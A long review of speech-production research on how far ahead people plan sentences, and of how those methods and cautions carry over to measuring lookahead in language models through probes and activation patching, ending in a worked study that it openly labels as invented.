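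Researchers disagree about how little of a sentence people can prepare before they start talking, though hardly anyone thinks they prepare all of it, down to its sounds. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, use the term radical incrementality for the extreme version of incremental planning, in which people start talking once they have the first phonological word, roughly one stressed word plus any small words attached to it, such as "the water". Someone explaining that 10 and 7 make 17 might think of 10 first and say "ten" before knowing how the sentence will end. Starting this early would explain how people can talk without long pauses. Supporters of advance planning think people must also prepare some later part of the sentence, such as the verb or a second noun, before they start.

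### Levels of preparation

Most theories divide speaking into stages, which Wheeldon and Konopka (2023) review in *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production*. In these theories, a speaker describing a woman giving a book to a man first forms a message that specifies who gives what to whom but has no word order yet.

In the next stage, grammatical encoding, the speaker selects words and builds a sentence structure that puts them in order. The choice of word can limit the structure. For example, "give" allows both "gives the man a book" and "gives a book to the man", while "donate" allows only the second pattern. The speaker then retrieves the words' sounds and pronounces them.

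Selecting a word and retrieving its sounds are separate steps. People with a word on the tip of their tongue have selected it but can't find all its sounds. An Italian speaker searching for "penna" (pen) in this state usually still knows that the word is feminine. Psychologists use the term lemma for a mental entry that contains a word's grammar but not its sounds.

A speaker can plan further ahead at one level than at another. They might have the gist of a whole sentence, the words of its first phrase and the sounds of only its first word. The levels also overlap in time, because people can select a later word while they pronounce an earlier one. Researchers therefore have to say which level an estimate of planning scope refers to. Choosing between "a" and "an", for example, requires a speaker to have prepared the sound of the next word.

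### The case for advance planning

Some of the oldest evidence comes from speech errors, which people make about once every thousand words. Researchers collect these errors from conversation and measure how far apart two exchanged words or sounds should have been. If a speaker says "put the fridge in the milk" instead of "put the milk in the fridge", they must have had "fridge" available three words early. Garrett (1975) found that exchanged words often come from different phrases, which suggests that people select words well ahead. Exchanged sounds, as in "sold coup" for "cold soup", usually come from words close together, so people seem to prepare sounds over a shorter distance.

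Picture-word interference lets researchers choose which word to test. In the basic version, people name a picture while ignoring a distractor word. Naming a picture of a cat usually takes longer if the distractor is "dog", because words with related meanings interfere with each other. It takes less time if the distractor is "cap", which shares sounds with "cat".

In Meyer (1996), Dutch speakers produced sentences such as "the dog is next to the baby" while hearing a distractor word related to one of the two nouns, and Meyer measured how long they took to start speaking. If a word related to "baby" delays the start of "the dog", the speaker must already have been working on "baby". Distractors related in meaning to either noun delayed the start, but distractors related in sound had an effect only if they resembled the first noun. So speakers had apparently selected both nouns before speaking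 but had prepared the sounds of only the first. This is strong evidence that speakers plan words in advance, although Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2015), in *The Timing of Verb Selection in Japanese Sentence Production*, suggest that repeating the same sentence pattern throughout the experiment may have widened the planning scope.

A late word that is hard to retrieve can also delay the start of a sentence without any distractor. Ferreira and Swets describe experiments by Griffin and colleagues in which people said "They saw the" followed by the name of a pictured object. Common names are easier to retrieve than rare ones, and the name's frequency affected how long people took to start speaking, even though the name came last.

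Similar evidence exists for sentence structure. Stallings, MacDonald and O'Seaghdha (1998) studied sentences in which the speaker can put the object last, as in "Mary introduced to Bill the new neighbour". People took longer to start speaking when they used an order that was unusual for the verb. Since the two orders differ only after the verb, speakers must have started planning the later structure before saying "Mary".

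### The case for incremental planning

Smith and Wheeldon (1999) compared sentences that use the same nouns but group them into different phrases. A speaker describing moving pictures might say "the dog and the kite move above the house" or "the dog moves above the kite and the house". People took longer to start speaking when the first phrase contained two nouns. If they had prepared the whole sentence first, both types should have taken about the same time to start. Smith and Wheeldon concluded that before people start speaking, they select the words of the first phrase and do much less work on later phrases.

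In *Syntactic priming in spoken sentence production*, Smith and Wheeldon used a related method. Speakers produced pairs of sentences that began with either the same kind of phrase or different kinds. When the phrases matched, onset latency for the second sentence fell by about 50 milliseconds. This suggests that people build the structure of the first phrase before speaking, since otherwise practice with it shouldn't help them start sooner. They may also build the rest of the structure before speaking.

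Wheeldon and Lahiri (1997) provide stronger evidence for small planning units at the level of sound. They gave Dutch speakers a phrase such as "het water" (the water) and asked "What do you seek?" The speakers had to reply as quickly as possible in a full sentence, "Ik zoek het water" (I seek the water). Only the complexity of the first phonological word affected onset latency. When speakers prepared their answer carefully before speaking, the complexity of the whole utterance affected latency.

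People also seem to prepare sounds from left to right. The seven experiments in *Rightward incrementality in encoding simple phrasal forms in speech production* used Dutch verbs with a separable particle, such as "opzoeken" (to look up), which becomes "zoek op" as a command. In each round, people gave one of three possible responses, and the researchers varied which part the responses had in common. If people can prepare the common part in advance, they should start faster. They did when the responses shared their first part, which is the particle in "opzoeken" and the verb in "zoek op", but not when the responses shared only the second part.

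Choices between sentence structures provide another argument for incremental planning. Having a choice should slow speakers down if the possible structures compete, but help them if they build a sentence from whichever word is ready. Victor Ferreira tested this in *Is It Better to Give Than to Donate* (1996) by showing people the start of a sentence, such as "I gave" or "I donated", followed by the words "toys" and "children" in either order. "Gave" allows either noun to come first, while "donated" requires "toys to children". People produced sentences more easily with verbs like "gave". They seem to have used this flexibility to say whichever noun was ready first, which fits incremental planning, but they could have made that choice before starting to speak.

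Onset latency shows only what happens before the first word, but eye movements let researchers follow preparation through the rest of the sentence, because people usually look at an object while they retrieve its name. Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the eyes say about speaking*, recorded the eye movements of people describing simple pictured events. The speakers began looking at each person or thing less than a second before naming it, and a second is two or three words at normal speaking speed. They also looked at the people and things in the order they mentioned them. Both findings held when the researchers reversed the picture, exchanged the characters' roles or changed the sentence structure. For a picture of bees stinging a man, a speaker might look at the man, start saying "A man is being stung by" and only then look at the bees.

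The same experiment supports the idea that speakers plan the message in advance. Their first eye movements resembled those of people who only had to understand the event, which suggests that they worked out who was doing what before choosing a subject. According to *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation*, people divide their attention between the characters for the first 400 to 600 milliseconds, and then look at them in order of mention. Message planning is also limited, which *Scope of Message Planning* (2025) attributes to time pressure and to how much information people can plan at once.

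### Saying the answer to a sum

Ferreira and Swets varied the difficulty of the end of a sentence while keeping its opening words the same. Their speakers solved addition problems and gave the result in sentences like "The answer is forty-seven". A speaker who prepares only "the answer" before starting to talk should start equally fast on every problem.

In an experiment by Brysbaert, Noël and Fias (1998), people added a one-digit and a two-digit number and said the answer aloud. French speakers, who say the tens first, started 56 milliseconds sooner with "21 + 4" than with "4 + 21". Dutch speakers, who say the equivalent of "five and twenty", started 51 milliseconds sooner with "4 + 21". The difference between the languages disappeared when people typed their answers. Brysbaert and colleagues concluded that people start speaking once they know the first part of the number and work out the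 rest as they go.

In their first experiment, Ferreira and Swets divided 96 students into three equal groups, who gave either the sum alone, "forty-seven is the answer" or "the answer is forty-seven". The problems used two two-digit numbers. In one set, which needed no carrying, the researchers varied the difficulty of the tens and ones columns separately. A column was easy if it added up to less than 5 and hard if it added up to more than 5:

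- 21 + 22 has easy tens and easy ones.
- 21 + 26 has easy tens and hard ones.
- 21 + 62 has hard tens and easy ones.
- 21 + 66 has hard tens and hard ones.

People with no deadline behaved as if they had calculated the whole sum before speaking. A hard tens column delayed the start by 203 milliseconds and a hard ones column by 274. The position of the sum made no difference to average latency, which was 2,299 milliseconds for the sum alone, 2,307 when it came first in the sentence and 2,281 when it came last. Problems that needed carrying took longer, from 3,145 milliseconds for the smallest sums to 3,862 for the largest, again regardless of the sum's position. These results contradict radical incrementality, at least for people who have no reason to hurry.

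The second experiment put 50 new students under time pressure. A bar on the screen shrank over two to four seconds, and the computer beeped if they hadn't started speaking by the time it disappeared. Ferreira and Swets also removed the problems that required carrying, added some easier ones and left each problem on the screen while people spoke. Everyone used the form "The answer is" followed by the sum. Four pilot participants had been free to use any full sentence, and all four chose this form every time, even though a longer opening such as "I think that the answer to that one is" could have given them more time.

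The table compares the two experiments on problems that add a pair of two-digit numbers without carrying. All figures are in milliseconds. The added latencies without a deadline are averages over the three response formats, and the other figures are for "The answer is" followed by the sum.

| Measure | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average onset latency | 2,281 | 634 |
| Added latency when the ones were hard | 274 | 26 |
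| Added latency when the tens were hard | 203 | −6 (not significant) |
| Average duration of "the answer is" | 460 | 750 |
| Added duration when the ones were hard | 13 (not significant) | 42 |
| Added duration when the tens were hard | −30 | 30 |

The 26-millisecond effect is important evidence for advance planning because these speakers started so quickly. Ferreira and Swets point out that people in another experiment took 608 milliseconds to read one word aloud. Yet the difficulty of the ones column, which determines the last word, affected when these speakers said "the".

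But speakers had not finished the calculation when they started talking. A hard ones column also lengthened "the answer is" by 42 milliseconds and the tens word, including any pause before it, by 89. On easier problems, such as 24 + 5, a hard ones column delayed the start by 22 milliseconds and lengthened "the answer is" by 106. This is some of the most direct evidence that people plan while they speak, because "the answer is" was the same in every sentence.

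An average of 26 milliseconds could mean either that speakers did a little of the calculation in advance every time, or that they did all of it in advance about one time in ten and none of it otherwise, since a tenth of 274 is about 27. The effects also reflect planning of the message more than planning of its wording, because a speaker who hasn't worked out the sum doesn't yet have anything to put into words.

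Ferreira and Swets conclude that incremental planning is a strategy under the speaker's control, not a fixed property of speech. Speakers given a deadline took about half a second longer to say the sentence but finished about a second sooner overall. They were just as accurate and said "um" or "uh" no more often, so people without a deadline seem to have prepared more than they needed to. Ferreira and Swets suggest that planning while speaking may be tiring, like running at full speed.

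### Word order or sentence structure

The words speakers prepare early are not necessarily the next ones they will say. *Word Order and Voice Influence the Timing of Verb Planning in German Sentence Production* (2017) contrasts two views of planning. Under linear incrementality, people prepare words or phrases in the order they will say them, beginning with whichever person or thing comes to mind most easily. Under hierarchical incrementality, they begin with how the participants in an event relate to each other, and these relations shape the sentence before they fill in the words.

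*The Interplay of Relational and Non-relational Processes in Sentence Production* describes evidence for the linear view from Gleitman and colleagues. Just before showing a picture, they briefly marked where one character would appear, without viewers noticing. When the cue drew viewers' eyes to that character, they were more likely to mention it first. This suggests that people can start with whatever catches their attention and build the sentence around it. However, the cue might also influence someone who had already understood the whole event and was choosing between two equally good subjects.

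Lee, Brown-Schmidt and Watson (2013), in *Ways of looking ahead*, tested whether speakers plan linearly or hierarchically by measuring onset latencies and word durations in picture descriptions. In "the lid of the jar that is cracked", where the lid is cracked, "jar" comes between "lid" and "cracked", but "cracked" modifies "lid". A linear planner would prepare "jar" before "cracked", while a hierarchical planner might prepare "cracked" along with "lid". They found that speakers plan words together when one depends on the other in the sentence structure, which supports the hierarchical view. Measuring planning scope as a number of words could therefore be misleading, because a speaker might have prepared a distant word and not a nearer one.

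Verbs are an important test of planning scope because they largely determine what else a sentence needs. In a model that Fernanda Ferreira proposed in 2000, a noun phrase can't become the subject of a sentence until the speaker has selected a verb, so people should never start a full sentence without one. An experiment by Lindsley (1975) fits this prediction. People describing one person touching another began speaking after they had selected the verb but before they had planned the object.

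In German, however, Schriefers, Teruel and Meinshausen (1998) found no sign of early verb selection. People described pictured actions while ignoring a distractor verb, such as "cry" for a picture of someone laughing. Related verbs delayed the start of speech only when the description began with the verb.

Momma and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on which noun comes first. Objects are more closely tied to verbs than subjects are, so people might need the verb before saying an object but not before saying a subject. Japanese suits this test because the verb comes last and speakers can leave out the subject. A picture of someone stroking a cat can elicit "neko-o naderu", literally "cat pet", where "-o" marks the cat as the object. A picture of a howling dog can elicit "inu-ga hoeru", "dog howl", where "-ga" marks the subject. Both sentences have two words and end in the verb.

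Twenty-four students described 12 pictures of each kind while ignoring a written verb that was either related in meaning to the target verb, as "rub" is to "pet", or unrelated. Compared with unrelated verbs, related verbs raised average onset latency from 736 to 764 milliseconds in sentences that began with an object, but only from 764 to 766 in sentences that began with a subject.

Two control experiments make the 28-millisecond delay in object-first sentences more convincing. When people said only the verb, related distractors slowed them by 33 milliseconds for the object pictures and 26 for the subject pictures, so the distractors worked for both. When people named only the nouns, the distractors had no reliable effect. The delay in object-first sentences was nearly as large as when people said only the verb, as one would expect if they usually selected the verb before starting to speak.

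The evidence that object-first and subject-first sentences differ is weaker. The difference in delay was not quite significant (p = 0.054), and a more cautious analysis gave p = 0.14. However, related distractors increased the spread of response times in object-first sentences but not in subject-first ones, and this difference was significant.

Even if the difference is real, its cause is uncertain. Momma and colleagues suggest that speakers may need the verb to mark the cat as an object, or that they may select all the words of a verb phrase together. A third possibility is that an action and the thing it affects form a single unit of meaning. In that case, people would prepare the verb early because of how they think about the event, and grammar might play little part.

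## Confounds in the speech studies and how the dispute changed

Experiments on planning scope in speech have given very different answers. Roeser, Torrance and Baguley, in *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production*, list studies that put the minimum scope at a whole clause, the first noun phrase, the first noun with its article, or even less. Most of these studies used the same few measures. The answers differ partly because people plan differently under different conditions, and partly because factors other than planning scope can affect each measure.

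### Leaving time for the second word

Griffin (2003) asked students to name two pictures in a row without pausing. The first name was either short, as in "wig carrot", or long, as in "windmill carrot". When the first name was short, the students started speaking 78 milliseconds later and looked at the second picture for 62 milliseconds longer before speaking. Griffin concluded that they delayed because saying "wig" would give them less time to prepare "carrot".

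This is a problem for experiments that compare onset latencies across sentences, such as Smith and Wheeldon's, in which people started speaking later when the first phrase had two nouns. "Kite" comes sooner in "the dog and the kite move" than in "the dog moves above the kite", so a speaker who wants to avoid a pause has to prepare more of that word before starting. Griffin suggested that people may prepare several words early to speak fluently, not because the grammar requires it.

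Meyer, Belke and colleagues (2007), in *Use of word length information in utterance planning*, replicated the effect on looking times but disputed the explanation. The effect also appeared when they replaced the second picture with a symbol (x or +) that people had to categorise, which left a second task but no second picture name to leave time for. The researchers attribute the effect to how people prepare the first word. People may look away from the first picture once they have all the sounds of its name, but be able to start speaking as soon as they have planned the movements for its first syllable. With a longer name such as "windmill", they have had more time to prepare "wind" by the time they look away, so they start speaking sooner afterwards.

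One of Griffin's own results seems to favour the timing explanation. When people said "next to" between the two names, which gave them more time, the length of the first name no longer affected when they started speaking. But the difference between the two versions of the task was not consistently significant, so this is weak evidence that the extra time removed the effect.

### Choosing when to start

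Onset latency also depends on how much people choose to have ready before they speak. In *Word length effects in object naming*, Meyer, Roelofs and Levelt (2003) had Dutch speakers name pictures with one- or two-syllable names. When all the names in a block were the same length, people took longer to start saying the two-syllable names. When a block mixed the two lengths, the difference disappeared. The researchers proposed that people always prepared the sounds of the whole word, but in mixed blocks started speaking as soon as they had the plan for pronouncing the first syllable.

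If so, the second syllable had no effect on latency in mixed blocks even though people had already prepared its sounds. The same could be true of a second noun or a verb, so a later word that doesn't delay the start of speech may still be partly prepared. A delay is better evidence, because it shows that the later word affected the speaker before they started. But it shows only how much people prepared in that experiment, and they might have been able to start with less.

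### Grouping by eye or by grammar

In Smith and Wheeldon's experiments, the two pictures named in a longer first phrase also moved together. People might have started later because they saw the pictures as a group, not because of the grammar. Martin and colleagues (2010) checked this by having people name the pictures from left to right without describing the movement. The delay disappeared, so seeing two pictures move together is not enough to cause it. The control isn't perfect, because people only listing names can ignore the movement, while people describing it have to notice which pictures move together.

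Martin and colleagues also ruled out the repeated verb as the cause of the delay before longer first phrases. In sentences like "the dog moves above the kite", the second content word was always "moves". If people prefer to have two content words ready before they speak, these sentences would be easier to start because one of the two never changed. But the delay remained when the verbs varied.

The delay might also have occurred because "the dog and the" is a longer first phonological word than "the dog". Allum and Wheeldon (2007) found the same delay in Japanese sentences whose first phonological words were matched, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

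Allum and Wheeldon's English results also suggest that timing isn't the only factor. People started about 100 milliseconds sooner on sentences like "the cup above the hat is blue" than on "the cup and the hat are blue". In the first sentence, "hat" comes about one syllable later, which gives the speaker slightly more time. But in Griffin's experiment, the long names had nearly two extra syllables on average and people started only 78 milliseconds sooner, so the extra syllable in "above" probably explains only part of the 100 milliseconds. Allum and Wheeldon propose that people prepare "the cup" alone in the first sentence but both nouns in the second, where the two have equal status.

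### Active words and selected words

The distractor experiments have a different problem. When a distractor related to a later noun delays the speaker, the speaker must already have been processing that noun in some way, but may not have selected it. In many theories, several related words become active before the speaker settles on one. *What do we know about the mechanisms of response planning in dialog?* (Corps, 2023) describes a disagreement about whether the sounds of unselected words also become active, or only those of the selected word. If the sounds of unselected words do become active, then even evidence that a speaker has activated a later word's sounds doesn't show that they have chosen the word. Similarly, being able to decode a word from a language model's hidden state doesn't show that the model has settled on it.

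The evidence about later nouns is also less consistent than it first appeared. In a 1997 follow-up to the 1996 distractor experiment, Meyer used very similar materials, but distractors related in meaning to the second noun no longer delayed the start of speech. Meyer and colleagues say the reason for the discrepancy is unclear, and conclude that people don't always select the second noun before speaking.

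They also report that in the 1996 experiment, distractors that sounded like the second noun slightly delayed the start of speech. This complicates the original conclusion that people had prepared the sounds of only the first noun. The sounds of the second may also have been active, but more weakly.

Eye movements can miss this kind of early activation. *Planning ahead* (Konopka, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the second picture for another while the speaker's eyes were moving towards it. People spent less time looking at the new picture if its name sounded the same as the old one's, as with a baseball bat and the animal. They must have started processing the old picture, apparently including the sound of its name, before looking straight at it.

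But people activating the names of everything in view can't explain all the distractor results. Momma and Ferreira (2021) had people say sentences such as "the octopus below the spoon is boiling". Distractors related to the verb, such as "melt", delayed the start of speech, but those related to the nearer noun, such as "knife", did not. If people activated the names of whatever they saw, "knife" should have had an effect too. This is good evidence that people can prepare a distant word before a nearer one, at least with verbs like "boil", whose subject undergoes the event. With verbs like "sleep", whose subject performs the action, the results varied between experiments.

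### What makes the scope larger or smaller

Because so many estimates conflicted, researchers began to ask what sets the scope, and at which level, instead of looking for a single number. Konopka studied this variation in two experiments. People described pictures with sentences such as "the axe and the saw are above the book". If speakers retrieve both nouns before starting, words with related meanings, such as "axe" and "saw", should interfere with each other, while unrelated words, such as "axe" and "cup", should not.

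The related pair delayed the start of speech only when people had just used the same sentence structure and the first noun was common and easy to retrieve. Under these conditions, people seem to have planned two nouns before speaking instead of one. If people build sentences word by word, only the ease of retrieving the first noun should determine how soon they get to the second. Recent practice with the structure also mattered, so Konopka concluded that structure guides early planning. The other conditions are harder to interpret, because people may have started retrieving the second noun, "saw", without getting far enough for it to interfere.

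Mental load can reduce how far ahead people plan their speech. Wagner, Jescheniak and Schriefers (2010) found that people retrieve fewer words in advance when the sentence structure changes from one trial to the next. This fits the suspicion that repeating one sentence pattern led people to plan further ahead in Meyer's 1996 experiment.

But a harder task doesn't reduce preparation at every level. Konopka, Meyer and Forest (2018) had Dutch speakers describe pictured events in Dutch and in English, their second language. In English, the speakers spent longer taking in the whole event before concentrating on the character they would mention first. People may therefore prepare fewer words but more of the message when speaking is difficult, and a single figure for planning scope wouldn't show this.

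The evidence on differences between people is weaker. Swets and colleagues (2014) found that English speakers with better working memory looked further ahead before starting to speak, but the group's 2021 study did not replicate this relationship.

### Planning in conversation

Conversation puts people under time pressure, much as the deadline did in the arithmetic experiments. Corps reports that just over half of the speaker changes in three collections of recorded conversations happened within 200 milliseconds. Naming a single picture takes 600 to 1,200 milliseconds, and preparing a complete utterance takes about 1,500.

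Corps argues that people don't always need to plan their reply while the other person is still talking, although they are commonly thought to do so. People often continue a point of their own instead of responding to what they have just heard, and they can start speaking with only part of their utterance ready.

Hesitations support the idea that people start speaking before they have everything ready. In a collection of American telephone conversations, 32% of sentences contained a disfluency, such as "uh", a repetition or a restart. Disfluencies also occur throughout utterances, though we would expect most of them at the beginning if people planned whole sentences first. They are an imperfect measure of planning trouble because speakers may say "uh" deliberately to warn listeners of a delay.

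Laboratory studies often leave disfluent speech out. Griffin, for example, told people not to pause and, in the first experiment, analysed only the 77% of trials in which they fluently produced the expected names. This is reasonable for studying how people achieve fluency, but it excludes many of the cases in which they may have prepared too little. Estimates from fluent trials could therefore overstate how far ahead people usually plan.

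People can speak fluently without having planned everything in advance. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) tracked people's eye movements while they described pairs of things in their own words, using phrases with modifiers (such as "small"). Speakers could add new information to a phrase after they had started saying it, with no sign of correction in their speech. So people can still be deciding what to say, as well as how to say it, while they talk.

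### Looking for plans in recorded speech

Recorded conversations avoid the artificial tasks, but they give no direct measure of what a speaker has prepared. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, tried to separate two influences on a speaker's words. Some words come easily because of what the speaker has just said, while others fit what the speaker is about to say. Their measure of the second influence is

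log p(word | earlier and later words) − log p(word | earlier words).

The measure is the conditional pointwise mutual information between a word and what follows it, given the words before it. In "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", the word "send" is hard to guess from the words before it but much easier to guess with the words after it, so the measure is high. After "I went to the post office to", "send" is already easy to guess, so the later words add little. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on transcripts of conversations to estimate the probabilities.

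The first analysis covered the durations of 435,795 words from telephone conversations. Speakers said a word more quickly when the later words made it more predictable, and this effect was stronger than that of the earlier words. There are at least two possible reasons. The word itself may have been easier to retrieve, or the speaker may have had the next words ready and so had no need to stall. A simpler measure, based only on the later words, predicted the durations better than the new measure did.

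The second study may be more informative about planning. It used 773 slips in which the speaker said a wrong word and then corrected it, as in "you simply have to take accumulate your sick leave". For each slip, the researchers modelled which of about 14,000 words the speaker would say by mistake. Words were more likely to slip in if they were common, resembled the intended word, or were predictable from the earlier context, and less likely if they fitted the later context.

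For example, one speaker said "the soviet military", corrected it to "the soviet government", and continued with "completely roll over and disappear". Compared with using the earlier words alone, including the later words raised the model's probability for "government" by a factor of about 2.4, but for "military" by only about 1.3. Upadhye and Futrell suggest that the earlier context makes certain words easily accessible whatever the speaker wants to say, while the later context reflects the speaker's goal. On this view, a slip can occur when the speaker says an accessible word instead of one that fits the goal better.

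The evidence for a plan is weaker than this contrast suggests, because the later words came after the correction. Once the speaker had said "government", they continued with words that suit it, so the later words could fit the correction better than the slip even if the speaker had planned none of them when the slip occurred. The researchers controlled for how closely each candidate resembled the corrected word in meaning and sound, but that may not remove the problem.

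The measure is also symmetrical, so it can't show the order in which people plan their words. Upadhye and Futrell acknowledge that it could be high because planned later words influenced the choice of the current one, or because the current word made the later ones easier to produce.

### Writing, and whether structure comes before words

Writing is a better test than speech of whether people prepare a whole phrase merely to sound fluent, because a writer can usually pause mid-sentence without the reader knowing. Roeser and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 32 people. Participants described moving pictures both aloud and by typing. Some sentences began with one noun, such as "Peter", and others with a pair, such as "Peter and the hat".

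People took longer to start a sentence that began with a pair, whether they were speaking or typing, so the delay is unlikely to come only from a wish to avoid pauses in speech. But the same people did both tasks, so they may have carried some of their speaking habits over to typing.

The experiments also tested whether people had to retrieve the second noun before starting to speak. In one, the researchers varied how hard the second picture was to name, and in the other two, they primed its name depending on where the person was looking. They found no support for such a requirement. If people prepare the phrase without necessarily retrieving its second noun, they are presumably preparing its structure.

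Other evidence suggests that the delay comes from retrieving words. Roeser and colleagues cite two studies in which the extra delay for paired nouns disappeared when people saw one of the pictures in advance. If people were slow because they had to build a more complex structure, knowing one of the nouns shouldn't have removed the delay. Wheeldon and colleagues (2013) found a more mixed pattern. Seeing the second picture in advance helped when its name belonged to the first phrase, but seeing the third didn't help even when all three names belonged to that phrase. People still took longer to start a phrase with three nouns than one with two. In that experiment, people seem to have planned structure further ahead than they retrieved words.

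Researchers still disagree about whether people build a sentence's structure first and then find words for it, or whether the first words they retrieve determine the structure. People may be able to do either, depending on which is easier at the time. It is also unclear how much the finding that people plan about a phrase ahead depends on the task. Most of the evidence comes from people describing a few pictures in sentence patterns the researchers chose. In conversation, people also have to decide what to say and can change their minds halfway through.

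## Designing a model study with the lessons of speech research

Language model researchers can use many of the experimental designs and warnings from speech research. Its theories are less useful, because models differ from speakers in ways that change what the measurements mean.

### What the two fields share

Researchers can't directly observe preparation in either speakers or language models. Psychologists infer it from a delayed start or a glance at a picture, and model researchers from a probe's accuracy or the effect of a patch. Researchers can inspect a model's hidden states, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent.

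Both fields also find that the scope depends on the task and on the level of preparation. *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* lists proposed planning units for speech sounds that range from a single sound to a whole intonation phrase, and suggests there may be no fixed unit. On easy questions, Xu and colleagues could read a rough answer from the model early, but on the parity task they could do so only after the last digit. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B sometimes switches between planning and improvising from one token to the next. Its base version could also solve the programming tasks that the chat version solved by improvising, but did worse on those that involved planning.

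*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) is the closest parallel to the speech experiments on sums. Models write the answer to a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry, which makes the middle column carry too. Just before Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B wrote the first digit, linear probes identified that digit accurately and the middle digit less accurately. The probes identified the last digit correctly less than 24% of the time.

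Baeumel and colleagues propose that these models look only one column ahead. This is enough to get the first digit right unless the middle digits add up to 9, in which case the carry into the first column depends on the last column. Both models made far more errors on the first digit in these cases.

They calculate that a model that looks one column ahead, and guesses when that isn't enough, would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. The two models scored between 94.6 and 98.0%. But they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, the only sum that forces a guess, so the rule should be right only about 95% of the time. Gemma-7B scored at least 97.1%, so it probably makes some use of the last column.

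These similarities don't show that models and people prepare words in the same way, because almost any system that does a limited amount of work before each output would look further ahead on some tasks than on others. Maar and colleagues cite the speech studies in suggesting that models could plausibly plan too, which is reasonable as a hypothesis to test.

### Where speakers and models differ

Model researchers can copy and edit hidden states, so they have less excuse than psychologists for relying on indirect evidence alone.

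A speaker who needs more time can pause, but a standard model runs the same number of layers for every token, so it has to write more tokens to do more computation before an answer. Some newer systems can also compute in hidden steps. In *LaTER* (2026), a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, without choosing a token, and later switches to written reasoning. Many such systems take a preset number of hidden steps, but *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that stopping earlier can give a better answer, and studies how to choose the number of steps during the run. For these systems, a horizon measured only in written tokens would leave out some of the computation, so researchers should report the hidden steps as well.

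Models also have no articulation stage, so they can't prepare later words while pronouncing earlier ones, as people do. A hidden state can contribute to the next token and hold information for later ones, but harder upcoming content doesn't make the current token take longer to produce. Part of the dispute between advance and incremental planning is about how preparation and pronunciation overlap, which has no counterpart in a model.

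Memory may be the most important difference between models and people. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) note that a transformer can retrieve words from thousands of words earlier and that its stored representations don't fade. When a passage is repeated, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, but people predict them much less accurately. Limiting a model's access to earlier words can make its predictions fit human reading times better. This evidence concerns reading, but memory matters for planning too, because a speaker who works something out early has to remember it, while a model can return to the prompt and work it out when needed.

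The table lists the closest matches between the two fields' methods and where each match fails.

| Speech research | Model research | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness criterion (how much a speaker has ready before starting) | Confidence threshold for the commitment point | The speaker's criterion affects when speech starts. The researcher's threshold has no effect on the model. |
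| Distractor word | Activation patching | A distractor can affect many words at once. A patch replaces chosen hidden states, sometimes creating combinations that never occur normally. |
| Onset latency | Lead | Latency is the time before the first word. Lead is a number of tokens before the answer. |
| Harder ending after the same opening | The same design | Extra work can delay a speaker. A model can leave the work until the last moment without any visible delay. |
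| How much later words help predict the current word | How much hidden states add to a text-only baseline | The later words may not have been planned yet. The hidden states exist before the answer. |

People answered sums just as accurately under a deadline, so *Planning to be incremental* suggests that they normally wait a while after deciding on the answer before they speak. A late start can therefore reflect a cautious readiness criterion rather than slow preparation. Similarly, a late commitment point in a language model can reflect a strict threshold for counting the model as committed.

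The last row of the table is the closest match in logic. Just as Upadhye and Futrell subtract what the earlier words predict, a model researcher can subtract what the text predicts:

gain = log q(answer | hidden state, text) − log q(answer | text),

where q is the probability that a trained predictor gives the answer.

### When earlier output changes the horizon

Speakers seem to prepare more words in advance after repeating the same sentence pattern. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, report that look-ahead in models also changes as their own output accumulates. They describe a model's expectations about its whole response s, given the text so far I, as

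P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) P(s).

P(s) is the prior probability of a response s, and P(I | s) is how well the text so far, I, fits that response. Yan and colleagues argue that prompts written by people differ slightly from text the model would write, so they leave more responses open and the prior has more influence at first. As the model adds its own text, the prompt has more influence and the plan changes, so a hidden state from early in the response is a poor guide to what comes later.

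To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of random adults. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 numbers, each with a different starting height. At each comma, a linear regression used the hidden state to predict the third number after the comma, eight tokens later. The share of variance it explained rose as each list went on, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen.

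This is good evidence that a measured horizon can depend on how much the model has already written. It is weaker evidence that planning becomes stronger, because Yan and colleagues report no text-only baseline. They chose the task because the numbers were supposed to be independent, but they used greedy decoding, which can make a list repetitive and therefore easy to predict from the text alone. They also report no test on held-out lists, although each regression had only 69 examples and thousands of inputs. Overfitting could inflate all the scores, but it wouldn't obviously produce a rise.

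The second experiment gave mixed results. The models continued lists of 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and then continued their own 64 numbers in a new prompt. If unfamiliar text causes the false first steps, the first new number should be less biased in the second case. For Llama, this held for three of the seven distributions. When the true mean was 0, for example, the average first number went from −9.6 to −2.7. But for two other distributions, the bias was significantly larger after Llama's own numbers, and for Qwen, no difference between the two cases was significant. The experiment also didn't measure how far ahead the models had prepared their output.

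Researchers should measure the horizon at a stated point in the conversation. To study the effect of accumulated text, they could repeat the test after 20 answers and give the text-only baseline the same history.

### A worked study: choosing the content and the distances

Suppose a team wants to know how far ahead an open chat model with 8 billion parameters commits to the outcome of a simple comparison. The study and its results are invented.

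Each prompt contains two additions, labelled A and B, and a question about which total is larger. The instructions are to begin the reply with "Of the two totals in the question, the larger one is" and then give the letter. If every word and the comma are single tokens, this opening has 12 tokens, so the last token of the prompt is 13 tokens before the answer. The team decides in advance to test at 2, 4, 7, 10 and 13 tokens before the answer.

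Researchers also check how the model divides its output into tokens. In the addition study, probes could read all three digits of the sum from Llama-3-8B before it wrote the first, but that model writes a three-digit number as one token, so the result is not evidence of lookahead beyond the next token.

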